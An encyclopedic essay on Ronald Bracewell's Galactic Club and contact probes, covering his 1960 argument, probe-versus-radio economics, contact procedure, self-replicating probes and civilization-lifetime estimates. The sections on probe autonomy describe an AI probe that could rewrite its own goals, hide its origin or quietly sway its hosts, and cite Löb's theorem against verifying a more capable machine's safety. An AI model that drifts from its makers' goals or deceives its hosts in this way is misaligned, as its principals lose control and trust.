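# Bracewell's Galactic Club: a network of civilizations that recruits by contact probe

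## What Bracewell proposed

The Galactic Club is a hypothetical network of civilizations across the Galaxy that are in contact with one another and that newcomers can join. The radio astronomer Ronald Bracewell described such a network in 1960 and used the name for a book in 1974. In his account, a newcomer first learns of the network when a member's automatic spacecraft arrives in its planetary system and tries to start a conversation. Later writers call such a spacecraft a Bracewell probe.

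Scientific discussion of contact with other civilizations was less than a year old when Bracewell took up the question. In 1959 the physicists Giuseppe Cocconi and Philip Morrison had suggested in *Nature* that advanced societies elsewhere might be beaming radio transmissions at us on 1,420 MHz, the frequency at which hydrogen gas in space emits, and that astronomers should listen there. Öpik (1964) recalled in *Physics Today* that the subject had seemed to "lack respectability" until that paper. Meanwhile, the astronomer Frank Drake was preparing equipment at Green Bank, West Virginia, to try it. From 8 April 1960 he pointed an 85-foot dish at two nearby stars, one at a time: Tau Ceti and Epsilon Eridani, both about ten light years away. His search, Project Ozma, was ending by late June, apparently without finding anything, according to N.Z. Press Association's *Astronomer Thinks Message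 Waiting* (1960). Listening for radio signals has remained the main form of SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence.

The Fermi paradox, named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, underlies all such searches. It is the conflict between the expectation that other civilizations exist and the lack of any sign of them. In 1960 the lack of signs was weak evidence that none existed, because hardly anyone had looked.

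Bracewell (1921–2007) built radio telescopes. He was born in Sydney, joined the Australian government's radiophysics laboratory during the Second World War, and took a doctorate at Cambridge on the reflection of long radio waves from the upper atmosphere. He wrote an early textbook of radio astronomy with Joseph Pawsey before settling at Stanford University in 1955. The most useful record of his later views on the Club is an interview he gave in Sydney in 2000, which Bhathal edited for publication in *Professor Ronald Bracewell* (2018).

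### Why send a probe

In *Communications from Superior Galactic Communities*, a two-page article in *Nature*, Bracewell (1960) agreed with the listeners that planets are common but disagreed with their method. Cooler stars such as the Sun spin slowly. The Sun does so because its planets hold 98 per cent of the solar system's angular momentum, so slow rotation in similar stars hints that they have planets too. With thousands of millions of planets in positions much like the Earth's, it is hard to deny that some have civilizations ahead of ours. Bracewell called these "superior communities", meaning superior in technology.

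Bracewell disagreed about how far away the nearest civilization was likely to be. He struck the double stars off Cocconi and Morrison's list of likely neighbours, because their planets seldom keep an even climate for long enough. That left Drake's two targets and Epsilon Indi, which could not be ruled out but were still unlikely to have a civilization. Unless superior communities are extremely abundant, Bracewell thought, the nearest one is probably at least ten times farther away than these stars, beyond 100 light years. He counted about a thousand "likely stars" within 100 light years, using the term for stars that astronomers could not yet exclude as unsuitable for life.

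With a thousand candidate stars, we do not know which one to listen to, and the other community does not know which one to call, so it has to divide its resources among all of them. Drake had estimated that signaling across ten light years would take at least about a megawatt. Bracewell wrote only that the transmitters would need to run "well above" that. Radio signals weaken with the square of the distance, so with the same antennas a transmitter 100 light years away would need a hundred times the power, or 100 megawatts, and a thousand of them would draw 100 gigawatts. They would also have to run for a very long time, since for most of the Earth's history nobody here could have received anything.

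So Bracewell asked whether the other community might prefer to send probes, as we were ourselves "on the point of doing". It could send a modest probe to each of the thousand stars, to enter a circular orbit in the zone where temperatures suit life. Each probe would be armoured against meteorites and radiation, draw its power from the star, and carry a durable radio transmitter to attract the attention of any technological civilization that appeared.

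A probe in our Solar System would need far less power to reach us than a transmitter at its home star. To match a one-watt signal from a probe as far away as the Sun, a sender 100 light years away using the same antennas would need about 40 terawatts. A highly directional antenna at the home star would narrow the gap but not come close to closing it. With a probe, the senders also wouldn't have to rely on us to guess the right star or wavelength. Bracewell concluded that we might do better to search our own Solar System for probes, since we would then be "effectively paying attention to all stars capable of reaching us".

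The proposal's weak point is the cost of the probes. The 1960 paper gives a figure for the transmitters but none for the spacecraft, and Bracewell's expectation of interstellar probes "probably during this century" proved far too optimistic. Forty years later, he described the economics to Bhathal by imagining an engineer whose job is to contact more civilizations and whose superiors want it done cheaply. The engineer might launch one probe a year, each about the size of a human head, on journeys lasting hundreds or perhaps thousands of years. At that rate, launching the first round of probes to a thousand stars would take a thousand years, so the plan is cheap only for a society that can wait.

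Radio may cost less than Bracewell assumed. In a 1970 lecture series at NASA's Ames Research Center, in which Bracewell also took part, Drake calculated that two 150-foot telescopes ten light years apart could exchange a 60-word telegram for a dollar's worth of power. Hills (1975), reviewing the published lectures in *Physics Today*, reported a general view that listening for microwaves was the best strategy, with probes perhaps valuable if a civilization lies within a few hundred parsecs (a parsec is about 3.3 light years). Readers of the interstellar-flight site Centauri Dreams have argued that a thousand targets need not require a thousand transmitters, because one transmitter can send a short burst to each star in turn.

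These are fair objections to Bracewell's cost estimate, but they weaken the rest of his argument less. Drake's telegram is cheap because both parties know where to point and when to listen, which strangers do not. A sender who cycles through a list of targets saves power but is off the air for any one listener most of the time. A probe can wait at its destination and keep working even if policy changes at home. In a passage of the book that a Centauri Dreams reader copied out, Bracewell observed that stopping the launches does not affect the chances of the probes already on their way, whereas a beacon stops transmitting when it loses funding.

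Bracewell never took this as a reason to stop listening for radio signals. *Life in Outer Space* (Bracewell, 1979), from a public lecture he gave in Australia in 1978, favoured radio searches for their "remote chance of success", though he expected little effort to go into them without a far larger antenna system. Most of the lecture was about finding planets around other stars, which would at least tell listeners where to point their antennas.

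### The chain of communication

Up to this point, Bracewell's 1960 argument requires only one other civilization. His second claim, made almost in passing, is that the superior communities are probably already linked in a "galaxy-wide chain of communication", so we need only expect the nearest one to be trying to reach us. The linked communities would coordinate their searches so that no two of them searched the same star. Our first contact would therefore bring us into a chain whose members have long experience with emerging communities like ours.

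In the paper, the network affects how many probes we should look for. If a hundred civilizations can reach the Sun, we might expect a hundred probes or many competing signals. But if those civilizations are in touch with each other, they can leave each star to whichever civilization is closest, and we should look for a single probe. Answering it would also put us in indirect contact with every civilization its makers know.

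Bracewell gave hardly any argument for the chain in that paragraph. In 2000 he argued for it from the ages of civilizations. If others exist, he reasoned, some are thousands of years ahead of us and have both more power to make contact and more reason to take the initiative. He saw no reason why their contact with us should be the first ever. Some small group must have found each other earlier, and that group would begin to organize contact with the rest. The argument assumes that we are typical, with some societies ahead of us and some behind. Bhathal records that Bracewell himself doubted this assumption, because humans are not typical among the species of Earth, the only case we can examine. The argument also requires civilizations to last long enough, and lie close enough together, to find one another, which he tried to estimate in the second half of the paper.

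Either claim could be true without the other. A civilization with no partners would have the same reasons to prefer probes to transmitters, and the thousand-star calculation would apply to it unchanged. A network could also recruit by radio, or by some method we have not thought of. Bracewell allowed for this in 1960, when he imagined a rare and very old association of long-lived communities that might seek us out "by special means that we cannot guess". Finding a probe would therefore not prove that a network exists, and a thorough search of the Solar System that found nothing would not rule out a network that uses another method.

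Writers who come to the paper through the book tend to merge the two. Freitas (1980), in *Interstellar Probes*, described Bracewell's messengers as searching for new members for the "Galactic Club", and traced the probe strategy to 1960. Bracewell encouraged this reading when he told Bhathal that the probe idea "was based on the assumption that there is a galactic club". He may have remembered correctly how he came to the idea, but the published argument starts with the probe and then moves to the club.

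The *New York Times* gave Bracewell's theories nearly two columns in June 1960, partly on the front page, and made him its "man in the news". According to the report that the N.Z. Press Association cabled to New Zealand, he believed that societies within the Galaxy might have made contact with each other long ago, and that the open question was whether ours would survive the few hundred years it needed to join them.

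### The book and the name

The 1960 paper does not use the word "club". The earliest firm date for the name is 1974, when the Stanford Alumni Association published Bracewell's book *The Galactic Club* in its Portable Stanford series. He may have used the name earlier, perhaps in his 1962 essay "Life in the Galaxy". He also spoke on the subject to a Stanford alumni conference in 1974, and a typescript of three talks survives as *Transcription of the Lectures of Ronald Bracewell* (1974).

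The commercial publisher W. H. Freeman reprinted the book in San Francisco the next year as *The Galactic Club: Intelligent Life in Outer Space*, and most later authors cite this 141-page edition (Bracewell 1975). The San Francisco Book Company printed it again in 1976. Bracewell's papers include contracts for British rights and for Dutch and Japanese translations, in a folder that the American radio observatory's archive lists as *Galactic Club contracts and literary rights*.

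The preface to Bracewell's book, which daviddarling.info's *Galactic Club* reproduces in part, describes a broader subject than the title suggests. Bracewell asks whether we have neighbours, whether we will contact them, whether they will be friendly or hostile, and whether humans will themselves expand into space and bring "fertility to the galaxy". He answers, "We do not know." He proposes to gather what the different sciences have to offer on these questions for students, teachers and interested laymen.

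The Club is one of two possibilities in the book. Bracewell told Bhathal that he had been following different lines of reasoning and trying to balance them. One possibility was that other civilizations exist and are already in touch, and the other was that we are alone and will be the beginning of any club that ever forms. Someone who knows only the title could easily think he had settled on the first.

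The book discusses the timing of the probes in more detail than the paper had. Bracewell thought a journey of 10,000 years might be reasonable, with the choice depending on reliability in transit, cost per craft and the number of launches a year that the budget allows. He concluded from such long journeys that interstellar contact is "not a contact between individuals, but a contact between civilizations", since whoever directs the launch will not receive the answer.

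### What the Club is

Bracewell described the Club to Bhathal as "the supposed group of intelligent civilizations that are already in contact", and added that perhaps they are trying to contact us. Together with the 1960 passage, this defines the Club as a group of civilizations that are joined by communication and look for further members together.

Members of the Galactic Club mostly exchange knowledge. In the 1960 paper, Bracewell rated the transfer of information above the transfer of material things, which takes too long. The club is much less than an empire, since nobody in these texts governs anyone or holds territory.

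The Club needs several species that originated independently and were left alone long enough to develop, so it differs from a galaxy settled by one species. Bracewell argued for that kind of settlement elsewhere. In *Man's Role in the Galaxy*, an essay reprinted in 1979, he calculated that migrants travelling at one per cent of the speed of light would cover the 30,000 light years to the Galaxy's centre in three million years, far less time than intelligence took to evolve on Earth. A galaxy filled this way would have many colonies with a single origin, and the first species to spread would hamper evolution wherever it arrived.

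It is also hard to find any body in the club that makes and enforces rules. The only common policy in the 1960 paper is to divide the work of searching. Members would need some agreement about who covers which stars, but Bracewell describes no authority behind it and no penalty for ignoring it.

Secondary accounts often add conditions of entry to the Club. According to daviddarling.info, our prospects of membership may depend on solving our environmental, political and sociological problems, and on reaching a certain proficiency in interstellar communication or transport. Later versions of the Club do describe civilizations as growing up. The biogeochemist David Schwartzman, whose ideas Centauri Dreams' *To Join the ‘Galactic Club’* (2010) discusses, imagined a "newly mature" world deciding to build a radio dish 500 kilometres across. Neither the 1960 paper nor the 2000 interview contains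 a test of merit. Describing what a visiting probe would conclude, Bracewell said, "We may not be intelligent but at least we're technological." A civilization has to use radio to be found, and then has to notice the probe and answer it to join.

The other addition is surveillance. The same entry says Bracewell proposed that races interested in our progress may be watching us, and his own words partly support this. In 1960 he supposed that the first probes might only listen for artificial radio signals, in which case a report on us could have started for home decades earlier. In 2000 he suggested that someone might have checked the Earth a couple of hundred years ago, heard no radio, and ruled us out for another few centuries. Both are checks for a transmitter, made to decide whether calling us is worth the trouble, and neither involves an interest in how we behave. Behavior matters in the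 1960 paper only because a society that destroys itself early will not be there when the probe arrives.

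## How a probe would make contact and act for its makers

A probe that reaches a radio-using civilization has to attract the attention of people who do not expect it, on an unknown wavelength and without a shared language. Bracewell sketched a procedure for this in 1960 and developed it more fully in the book, which *Immortal Interstellar Probes* (Wentworth, 2018) paraphrases at length.

### The opening exchange

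The probe first listens for signals from the planet. Any signal it picks up has evidently passed through the atmosphere, and someone there presumably has a receiver tuned to it. This settles which wavelength the probe should use, a choice Cocconi and Morrison could only guess at.

Next the probe sends the signal back on the same frequency. People on the ground hear their own broadcast again, seconds or minutes late. A delay of three seconds would put the source 450,000 kilometres away, a little beyond the Moon, and direction-finding equipment would show that it lies out in space. The echo gets attention without any shared language, because listeners will recognize what they have just sent. Radio operators had reported such echoes in the 1920s, though Bracewell, according to Time, doubted that they were deliberate. A plain repeating signal would be simpler, as one reader of Centauri Dreams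 objected, but the probe would then have to guess what strangers find unusual.

The probe still doesn't know whether anyone has noticed its echoes, so it waits for us to repeat the signal to it once more. In the book, the station does this by breaking its transmission into short phrases, with gaps that keep each phrase from overlapping with its echo. The probe detects that the transmission now has a rhythm that depends on the probe's own distance, which shows that the station has heard it, and it stops echoing. A natural reflector could not stop, so the station now knows that the probe has heard it too.

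The probe then runs tests to guard against accident and to measure our equipment. It makes each reply weaker until the station stops responding, which shows how sensitive our receivers are, and then returns to full power. It shifts its frequency in small steps to determine whether we can follow and which frequencies the atmosphere lets through. Bracewell noted that a commercial broadcaster would struggle to keep up, but a station with an adjustable transmitter could lead the probe to a more convenient channel. The probe also measures our bandwidth to determine how fast we can receive data. Once its message has begun, it keeps asking for confirmation, because the planet's rotation takes it out of any one station's range within hours.

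The message might open with a television picture of a constellation, which can show without words where the probe came from. In the book, the view closes in on the home star and then on its planets. This requires a common television format. The probe can repeat its picture until our engineers work out the format and send the picture back, or it can adopt our format and transmit circles and squares until we return them.

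For the last stage, conversation, Bracewell suggested that we teach the probe our language by transmitting a pictorial dictionary. He reckoned drawings could define thousands of words and animation could add many verbs and adverbs. The probe's first sentences might sound quaint, but we could send back corrections, and either side could rephrase whatever the other failed to understand. The method depends on the hosts being able to see. Humans can, but the probe's makers would have had to guess that before launch.

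### Lasting the journey

Bracewell chose a 10,000-year journey because he reasoned that a community prepared to wait 1,000 years does not need to hurry. A probe that takes 10,000 years to cover 100 light years travels at a hundredth of the speed of light, while one that takes 1,000 years travels at a tenth. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so the slower probe needs only a hundredth of the energy, but its electronics have to last ten times as long.

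Bracewell thought engineers could already predict such lifetimes. His example was a transatlantic telephone cable with vacuum-tube amplifiers along the sea floor. The whole system had to work for twenty years. Nobody had tested the parts for that long, but engineers could simulate the ageing and predict the cable's life with confidence. Transistors deteriorate at a rate that depends on their temperature, so they might last indefinitely in the cold between the stars. A thin coating would protect the craft from erosion, because meteorites in space lose between 0.2 and about 10 millimetres of surface in a million years, or at most a tenth of a millimetre in 10,000 years.

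This applies a method that worked for twenty years to a period 500 times as long. Voyager 1 and 2, among the longest-lived spacecraft so far, were in their 41st year when Wentworth wrote. The wait after the journey may be harder than the journey itself. The probe in the 1960 paper settles into an orbit at moderate temperatures, where transistors age faster, and waits for a civilization to appear, possibly for much longer than it travelled. Hein and Baxter (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel*, a study of what the computers on such missions would have to do, expect that the probe would need to replace its computing modules regularly. Bracewell similarly suggested that the probe could make some of its components as it neared the star.

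### Whether probes beat radio

In *Interstellar Probes*, Freitas compared the two methods at the limits that physics sets on any technology. He measured how many bits per second a sender gets for each joule. For photons, he took Claude Shannon's formula for the capacity of a channel, let the bandwidth equal the carrier frequency, and divided by the energy of one photon. The result is

log₂(1 + S/N) / h

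where S/N is the ratio of signal power to noise power and h is Planck's constant. For matter, he supposed that the whole mass of the probe stores data, in energy steps as fine as the uncertainty principle allows. Dividing by the probe's total energy gives

√(1 − v²/c²) / h

where v is the probe's speed and c the speed of light. He then multiplied the figure for matter by v/c, to allow for slow delivery.

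At a tenth of the speed of light the square root is 0.995, and the correction brings the probe down to about 0.1/h. Photons reach 1/h, ten times as much, when the signal is only as strong as the noise, and almost 10/h, a hundred times as much, at a signal-to-noise ratio of 1,000. Even at its best speed, about 71 per cent of the speed of light, the probe reaches only 0.5/h, half the lower figure for photons.

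Freitas considered such differences too small to matter to a civilization that commands the full output of its star, the least advanced kind he expected to build either beacons or starprobes. But the result depends heavily on his assumptions. He counted the energy equivalent of the probe's entire mass, as though the launch used it up. If he had counted only the probe's kinetic energy, which is about 200 times less at this speed, the probe would have been more efficient in both cases, by factors of 20 and 2. He also favored the beacon by leaving out the spreading of the radio beam. However, his formula favored the probe by letting one gram of it hold some 10⁴⁷ bits for a one-second reading, vastly more than any known material can store.

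Rose and Wright (2004) argued in *Inscribed matter as an energy-efficient means of communication with an extraterrestrial civilization* that earlier work had favoured radio because of a perceived need for haste. If the message doesn't have to arrive quickly, sending it inscribed in a physical object can take far less energy than radio. *Inscribed Matter Communication* (2016) puts the advantage at a factor of about 10¹⁵ at 10,000 light years. The advantage grows with distance because a radio signal weakens on the way, while an object takes the same energy to launch however far it is going.

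Hippke, Leyland and Learned (2017), in *Interstellar communication. VII. Benchmarking inscribed matter probes*, checked the idea using a more practical storage density of 10²³ bits per gram and dust shielding, which adds little weight below a fifth of the speed of light. To match a probe travelling to the nearest star at a tenth of light speed, a radio link would need dishes roughly 100 kilometres across at both ends. But with a small telescope placed where a star's gravity focuses incoming light, photons would be the better choice out to thousands of light years. Probes are still the better choice when they travel slowly, or when the aim is to leave something in a planetary system.

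Neither calculation addresses getting noticed, which Bracewell thought was the main problem. *Limits of Detecting Extraterrestrial Civilizations* (2021) notes that inscribed matter saves energy on large messages, but a recipient still has to distinguish the object from its surroundings. The Bracewell probe addresses this by combining a physical object with a transmitter, as *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) also describes. In *Micron-Scale Technosignatures*, Pinault, Lacki and colleagues (2026) instead imagine "Bracewell Particles", engineered grains about a thousandth of a millimetre across. These would take very few resources to send, but we could hardly converse with one.

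A probe that can converse has to be heavier, perhaps much heavier, than the head-sized craft Bracewell imagined. Hein and Baxter estimated that, with the technology of the 2050s, a probe with the computing power of a human brain would weigh about 260 tonnes, mostly solar cells and radiators. Accelerating it to one per cent of light speed and stopping it again would take at least as much energy as running a 100-megawatt transmitter, the power needed to signal across 100 light years, for 740 years. At ten per cent, the equivalent is 74,000 years. The slow probe would therefore use less energy than a beacon transmitting throughout its 10,000-year journey, but the fast one would use far more. A five-kilogram probe would use less than the beacon at either speed. The 260-tonne estimate is probably too high, since present-day chatbots converse with much less computing power than Hein and Baxter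 allowed.

Freitas preferred probes mostly for reasons other than energy. A probe near the Earth could answer a question in a fraction of a second, whereas an exchange with a star 100 light years away takes two centuries. Once launched, a probe needs nothing more from its makers, while a beacon wastes all the energy it radiates until somebody listens. A probe can also hide its origin, which a beacon always reveals. It could conceal where it sends its reports by using coded messages, false trails or relays in uninhabited systems.

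Gertz (2016), in *ET Probes*, made a similar case and put more weight on timing. A probe can deliver its information even after its makers have died out. They could launch it when they first detect signs of life in a planet's atmosphere, and it could take millions of years to arrive. Gertz concedes that they could expect no reply for perhaps hundreds of millions of years. By radio, civilizations 500 light years apart could trade everything they know in less than 10,000 years. The motive for a probe would probably be altruism or the wish to leave something behind, and a single rich individual could act on it.

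That drawback is serious for the Galactic Club. A message in a bottle can serve its purpose without a reply, but a network can't recruit new members unless someone is there to answer when they call.

### Deciding alone

Bracewell thought in 1960 that once contact had been made, the remaining details would "present no problems". That may be true of the engineering, but the probe would also have to make decisions without consulting anyone, some of them before contact. In the arrival sequence in *Xenology*, the probe scans its target from half a light year away, corrects its course and starts to brake, then looks for the glow of dust around the star to find the plane in which the planets orbit.

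The probe must then judge whether it has found a civilization. Bracewell's probe listens for radio signals, so anyone it detects can probably answer. Hein and Baxter mention that a probe could instead look for structures on a planet's surface. Such a probe would have noticed ancient Rome, but the Romans had no radio to receive its call.

Choosing whom to address is harder. Bracewell thought that a single country might try to keep the probe to itself for prestige or advantage, that a rival might attack it for that reason, and that a minor power might jam its signal. He proposed that the probe lower its power until only organizations with large antennas, sensitive receivers and worldwide connections, such as NASA, could still hear it, and then deal with those. The planet's rotation would favor organizations with worldwide connections, since no single station could keep the probe above its horizon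 all day. But an organization with good equipment can't necessarily speak for everyone else. NASA answers to one government, and others might well object.

The probe also has to decide how much to disclose. Hein and Baxter call such a probe an Ambassador. They would order it not to harm its hosts and not to endanger humanity by revealing the Earth's position to a hostile culture. It might also disguise the direction it came from. Gertz would let the probe judge whether its hosts are a threat and give out its return address only if they are not. Neither policy fits well with Bracewell's opening picture, which shows the home star before the probe has learned anything about its hosts except their radio equipment.

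If the hosts look dangerous, the probe can keep quiet, withdraw or destroy itself. Hein and Baxter treat the meeting as a game between two agents who each try to model the other. They conclude that a meeting between one probe and one host would be competitive, because two independently designed minds would almost certainly have different goals. This follows only from their definitions, which count agents as cooperative only if their goals are identical. Agents with different goals can still both benefit from dealing with each other, as buyers and sellers do.

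Hein and Baxter also argue that the probe could not prove a more capable alien machine to be safe, even if it could examine the machine's entire program. They rely on Löb's theorem, which says that if a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then the system can already prove the statement itself. A system therefore cannot guarantee in general that what it proves is true. Researchers have met the same obstacle when asking how a machine could show that a more powerful successor is safe, and Hein and Baxter extend it to alien machines. The theorem does not rule out every particular guarantee, because a weaker machine can check a proof that a stronger one supplies. Hein and Baxter think a harmless encounter is possible, perhaps through empathy.

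If a probe comes to us, its makers are by assumption the superior community, so we would be examining a machine that may understand us better than we understand it. Hein and Baxter cite the visiting probe in Arthur C. Clarke's novel *The Fountains of Paradise*, which reveals almost no advanced technology but takes apart the arguments for religion. They cannot tell whether it meant to change human culture, and the novel's characters would have been no better able to tell.

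### Whom the probe speaks for

A probe's knowledge and instructions date from its launch. After a 10,000-year journey they are at least 10,000 years old, and older if the probe has had to wait. Gertz suggests that the makers might send successive versions, as we might have followed a probe about Newton and Beethoven with one about Einstein and Elvis. Hein and Baxter suggest transmitting updated software, which would travel at the speed of light. Both remedies work only if the makers are still alive and interested, and two versions might arrive with conflicting orders.

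Because fixed rules may be wrong for a situation that nobody foresaw, the makers could instead give the probe more freedom to adapt. Özkural (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and Brain Simulation Probes for Interstellar Expeditions*, proposes a "semi-autonomous" controller with built-in safety guarantees that limit what it may do. Hein and Baxter consider a much freer program that rewrites any part of itself, including its goals, whenever it can prove that the change will bring a higher reward. They say it is an open question how to stop such a program from taking harmful actions. A probe that has rewritten its own goals may also no longer represent its makers.

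A probe can keep promises about things it controls, such as its data and its own silence. Gertz imagines a bargain in which the makers lock the probe's information and demand that we recreate their species from its genome in exchange for the password. The probe and humans could both carry out that bargain here. But a promise that the makers will leave us alone, or admit us to the Club, depends on people who may no longer exist. At best, the probe could agree to terms subject to approval from home, as a human diplomat does. If home were 100 light years away, getting that approval would take 200 years.

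Hein and Baxter recommend that, before we launch such a probe ourselves, we debate and agree on a public protocol to guide it, following the existing rules on planetary contamination and signal detection. The protocol would give the probe's instructions some authority at launch, though later generations might not feel bound by them.

Bracewell's plan does include one promise on the makers' behalf, that someone on the home world will be listening at times and on a frequency the probe gives its hosts. A reply from the home star would also be the best evidence of whom the probe represents, especially if it matched a code that the probe had given us beforehand. We could confirm that the star in the opening picture has planets and rotates as the probe's film shows, but any civilization with good telescopes could have learned as much.

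The check takes two centuries, and it fails if the makers are extinct. It is also impossible if the probe conceals its origin. Freitas and Gertz count the security this gives the makers as an advantage of probes, but it also makes probes harder to trust. A probe that claimed to represent the whole Club would need more confirmation, because a reply from its home star would confirm the claim for only one member.

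### Copies that drift

Bracewell's probes did not reproduce. Later writers proposed self-replicating probes, which would build copies of themselves from local material so that their makers need not launch more. Frank Tipler used them to argue that we are alone. Copying introduces errors, and an error that helps a probe reproduce will spread whether or not it serves the makers' purpose.

Copying errors might produce mutant probes that consume other probes, or they might accumulate until the probes could no longer reproduce. *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?* (2016) argues for the second outcome. More accurate copying takes longer, so makers with limited lifespans would settle for copying that is accurate enough to cover their own neighbourhood, and the probes would die out beyond it.

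The simplest reply, in *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales* (2013), is that engineers, unlike biological evolution, have foresight. Predator probes would also have to stop to reproduce, just as their prey do. Those that arose on one side of the home world would never catch the probes spreading out on the other, according to *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011). *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes* (2019) applies the equations that ecologists use for predators and prey to a network of stars. In its simulations, the populations oscillate or settle down, depending on birth and death rates, but large numbers of the original probes can survive.

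Makers could also build safeguards into their probes. *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes* (2022) considers probes that accept others with slightly different designs as kin, and a "kill code" that disables a probe that becomes a predator. Because mutation can damage these safeguards too, the paper recommends keeping a probe's system for recognizing its own kind separate from its system for gathering material, so that a single error is less likely to corrupt both.

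These replies mostly address whether enough probes would survive, but a contact probe must also keep its message intact. Mutations that make a probe worse at copying itself tend to disappear, but one that garbles the dictionary, or the rule about when to reveal the home star, doesn't slow reproduction, and every descendant inherits it. Makers could have each new probe compare several stored copies of its instructions, much as Hippke and colleagues would use duplication to repair cosmic-ray damage. That should make such errors rare, provided the comparison itself keeps working.

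Launching every probe from home, as Bracewell proposed, avoids the problem but makes the programme longer. It also avoids Wentworth's objection that a civilization might not welcome a probe that began by mining its planetary system to build more probes, however peaceful it claimed to be.

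## Whether one network could form

In the second half of his 1960 paper, Bracewell worked out how far apart civilizations would be and how long they would have to last for a chain of communication to be possible.

### Number, distance and lifetime

Bracewell started with the ten billion likely stars, about 5 per cent of all the stars in the Galaxy. He supposed that each takes five billion years on average to produce a superior community, roughly the time it took on Earth. If N communities exist at once, the fraction of likely stars that have one is

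p = N / 10¹⁰

A likely star therefore has a community for that fraction of the time. Since the wait for one is five billion years, the average community has to last

L = p × 5 × 10⁹ years

We should expect to search about 1/p likely stars to find the nearest community. Bracewell used a model of how the Galaxy's mass is distributed to estimate how far out we would have to look to include that many stars. He trusted the model only to within a factor of ten.

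In one of the two cases Bracewell worked through, the Galaxy has ten million communities with an average lifetime of five million years. One likely star in a thousand has a community, and the nearest is 100 light years away. He thought this left "ample time" to explore the thousand stars in range and establish a chain. A radio exchange between two neighbours would take 200 years, so they could complete 25,000 in a lifetime. His argument for probes used the same thousand stars, so it already assumed a Galaxy with ten million civilizations.

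If the galaxy had only a thousand communities, one in ten million suitable stars would have one. A community's nearest neighbor would be 2,000 light years away, and communities would last 500 years on average, so a typical sender would be extinct long before its first message arrived. Bracewell concluded that such lifetimes are too short for interstellar traffic.

Combining the two formulas gives N = 2L, with L in years. In both cases two communities arise and two collapse every year, so the population depends only on how long they last. If likely stars are evenly spread, neighbours could complete one radio exchange within an average lifetime once there are about 5,000 communities lasting 2,500 years each. A probe travelling at a hundredth of the speed of light would arrive before its makers' community collapsed only if there were about 95,000 communities lasting nearly 50,000 years each.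 That population is about a hundredth of the one in Bracewell's optimistic case.

Bracewell allowed that, as an exception, a few communities might become almost permanent even if most die young, perhaps by gaining control of whatever kills the others. If some of these lay close together, they could form an "ancient association". He wasn't sure that they would care about us. With two societies collapsing every year, they might already have satisfied their curiosity by digging up ruins closer to home, although the chance to observe a technology near its peak might tempt them.

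The exception may need less luck than Bracewell thought. Suppose one community in 20,000 lasts five million years and the rest last about 250 years. The average is still 500 years, but the long-lived communities accumulate until they make up half of the thousand that exist at any time. They would typically be about 2,700 light years apart, close enough for some 900 radio exchanges in a community's lifetime. They would depend on chance to bring them together only if there were far fewer of them.

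### The steady state

All of this assumes what Bracewell called "secular equilibrium", in which communities arise as fast as they die out. Kipping and Lewis (2024), in *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?*, derive a modern version of his calculation. They let r be the rate at which civilizations arise on an empty site, divided by the rate at which existing ones die. The fraction of sites occupied is then

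F = r / (1 + r)

In Bracewell's optimistic case, r is 0.001 and this formula gives almost exactly his p. The two differ only when civilizations are so common that empty sites become scarce.

When lifetimes are short compared with the wait for a new civilization, the population reaches its steady level within a few average lifetimes. In Bracewell's cases, this takes at most some tens of millions of years, a small part of the Galaxy's history. Assuming a steady population is therefore reasonable as long as the birth rate changes slowly.

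The birth rate is much less certain. Kipping and Lewis point out that r has no known lower limit and that a value of 10⁻³⁰ would fit everything we have observed. Bracewell's five billion years comes from a single planet, and we could only have found ourselves on a planet where a civilization had arisen. If likely stars produce communities a thousand times more rarely than he supposed, a new one arises every 500 years. Ten million could then coexist only if each lasted about five billion years, longer than the Earth has existed.

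The steady state also fails if civilizations spread. Bracewell counted one community per star and assumed that each arose independently, but a species that settles other systems raises the birth rate of communities wherever it goes. Kipping and Lewis cite an estimate that craft moving at only 30 kilometres per second, helped by the motion of the stars, would fill the Galaxy in less than a billion years. We would then find the Galaxy partly occupied only if we were living during a fairly brief transition. In his 1979 essay, Bracewell imagined an observer who inspects the Galaxy at regular intervals and finds isolated pockets of intelligence on one visit and intelligence everywhere on the next. His 1960 formula cannot describe such a change because it assumes a steady state.

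### How a club would grow

In *Networking with Our Galactic Neighbors*, a chapter written shortly before 2000, the psychologist Albert Harrison described how the network could grow from its first link to the whole Galaxy, which Bracewell had not done. In his account, the Galactic Club begins when two civilizations find each other. It grows as each keeps searching, adding single societies or clusters whose members have already met. Several clubs might start separately, and distance might confine even a mature one to part of the Galaxy.

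Harrison cites Bracewell's book for the figure of 300 million potential members if eligible societies are 30 light years apart. By the 1960 formula, societies would have to last 150 million years on average for there to be that many. A club of that size would be stable, since losing one planetary system would leave most members unaffected, but it would also be very slow. Harrison expects larger social systems to change more slowly, and every decision would have to wait for messages to cross interstellar space.

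He also gives the club some authority, which Bracewell had not. Drawing on a theory that compares living systems from cells up to international bodies, he suggests that a loose network might develop into something like the United Nations or the European Union and make decisions above the level of any single member. It would enforce them mostly by giving useful knowledge to members in good standing and withholding it from those that refuse to cooperate. This would work best on newcomers with only one contact. A society with several neighbours could get the same knowledge from any neighbour willing to share it, and the rest of the club might not find out for centuries.

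Harrison distinguishes two ways we could join. As founders, we would meet another isolated society with no more experience of aliens than we have. Misunderstandings would be likely, and we would build up further contacts slowly. As inductees, we would meet a society that had dealt with many others and could draw on what they had learned. It could even interpret for us with societies we would never understand directly. In his 1960 paper, Bracewell expected us to join as inductees.

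Harrison thinks induction would be safer, because an established member would already have worked through the insecurities of first contact. Induction could still overwhelm us with the knowledge of many civilizations at once, but he expects experienced members to know how to pace what they share. He doubts that members would all become alike, because there would be many of them, far apart.

Harrison suspects that the Galaxy may already be in an age of large networks, so our first contact could well be with a member of one. His main reason is a calculation that the civilizations we should expect to meet are 2.8 billion years older than ours. In a steady state, though, the civilizations alive at any time have existed for roughly one average lifetime. His argument therefore works only if civilizations last hundreds of times longer than the five million years in Bracewell's optimistic case.

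### Whether the first civilization could set the rules

Contact alone would not make a club's members agree on how to treat newcomers. Hair (2011), in *Temporal dispersion of the emergence of intelligence*, suggested that they might agree if all later civilizations followed the lead of the first. He simulated when civilizations emerge and found that the first might have been alone in the Galaxy for up to 300 million years, thousands of times longer than light takes to cross it.

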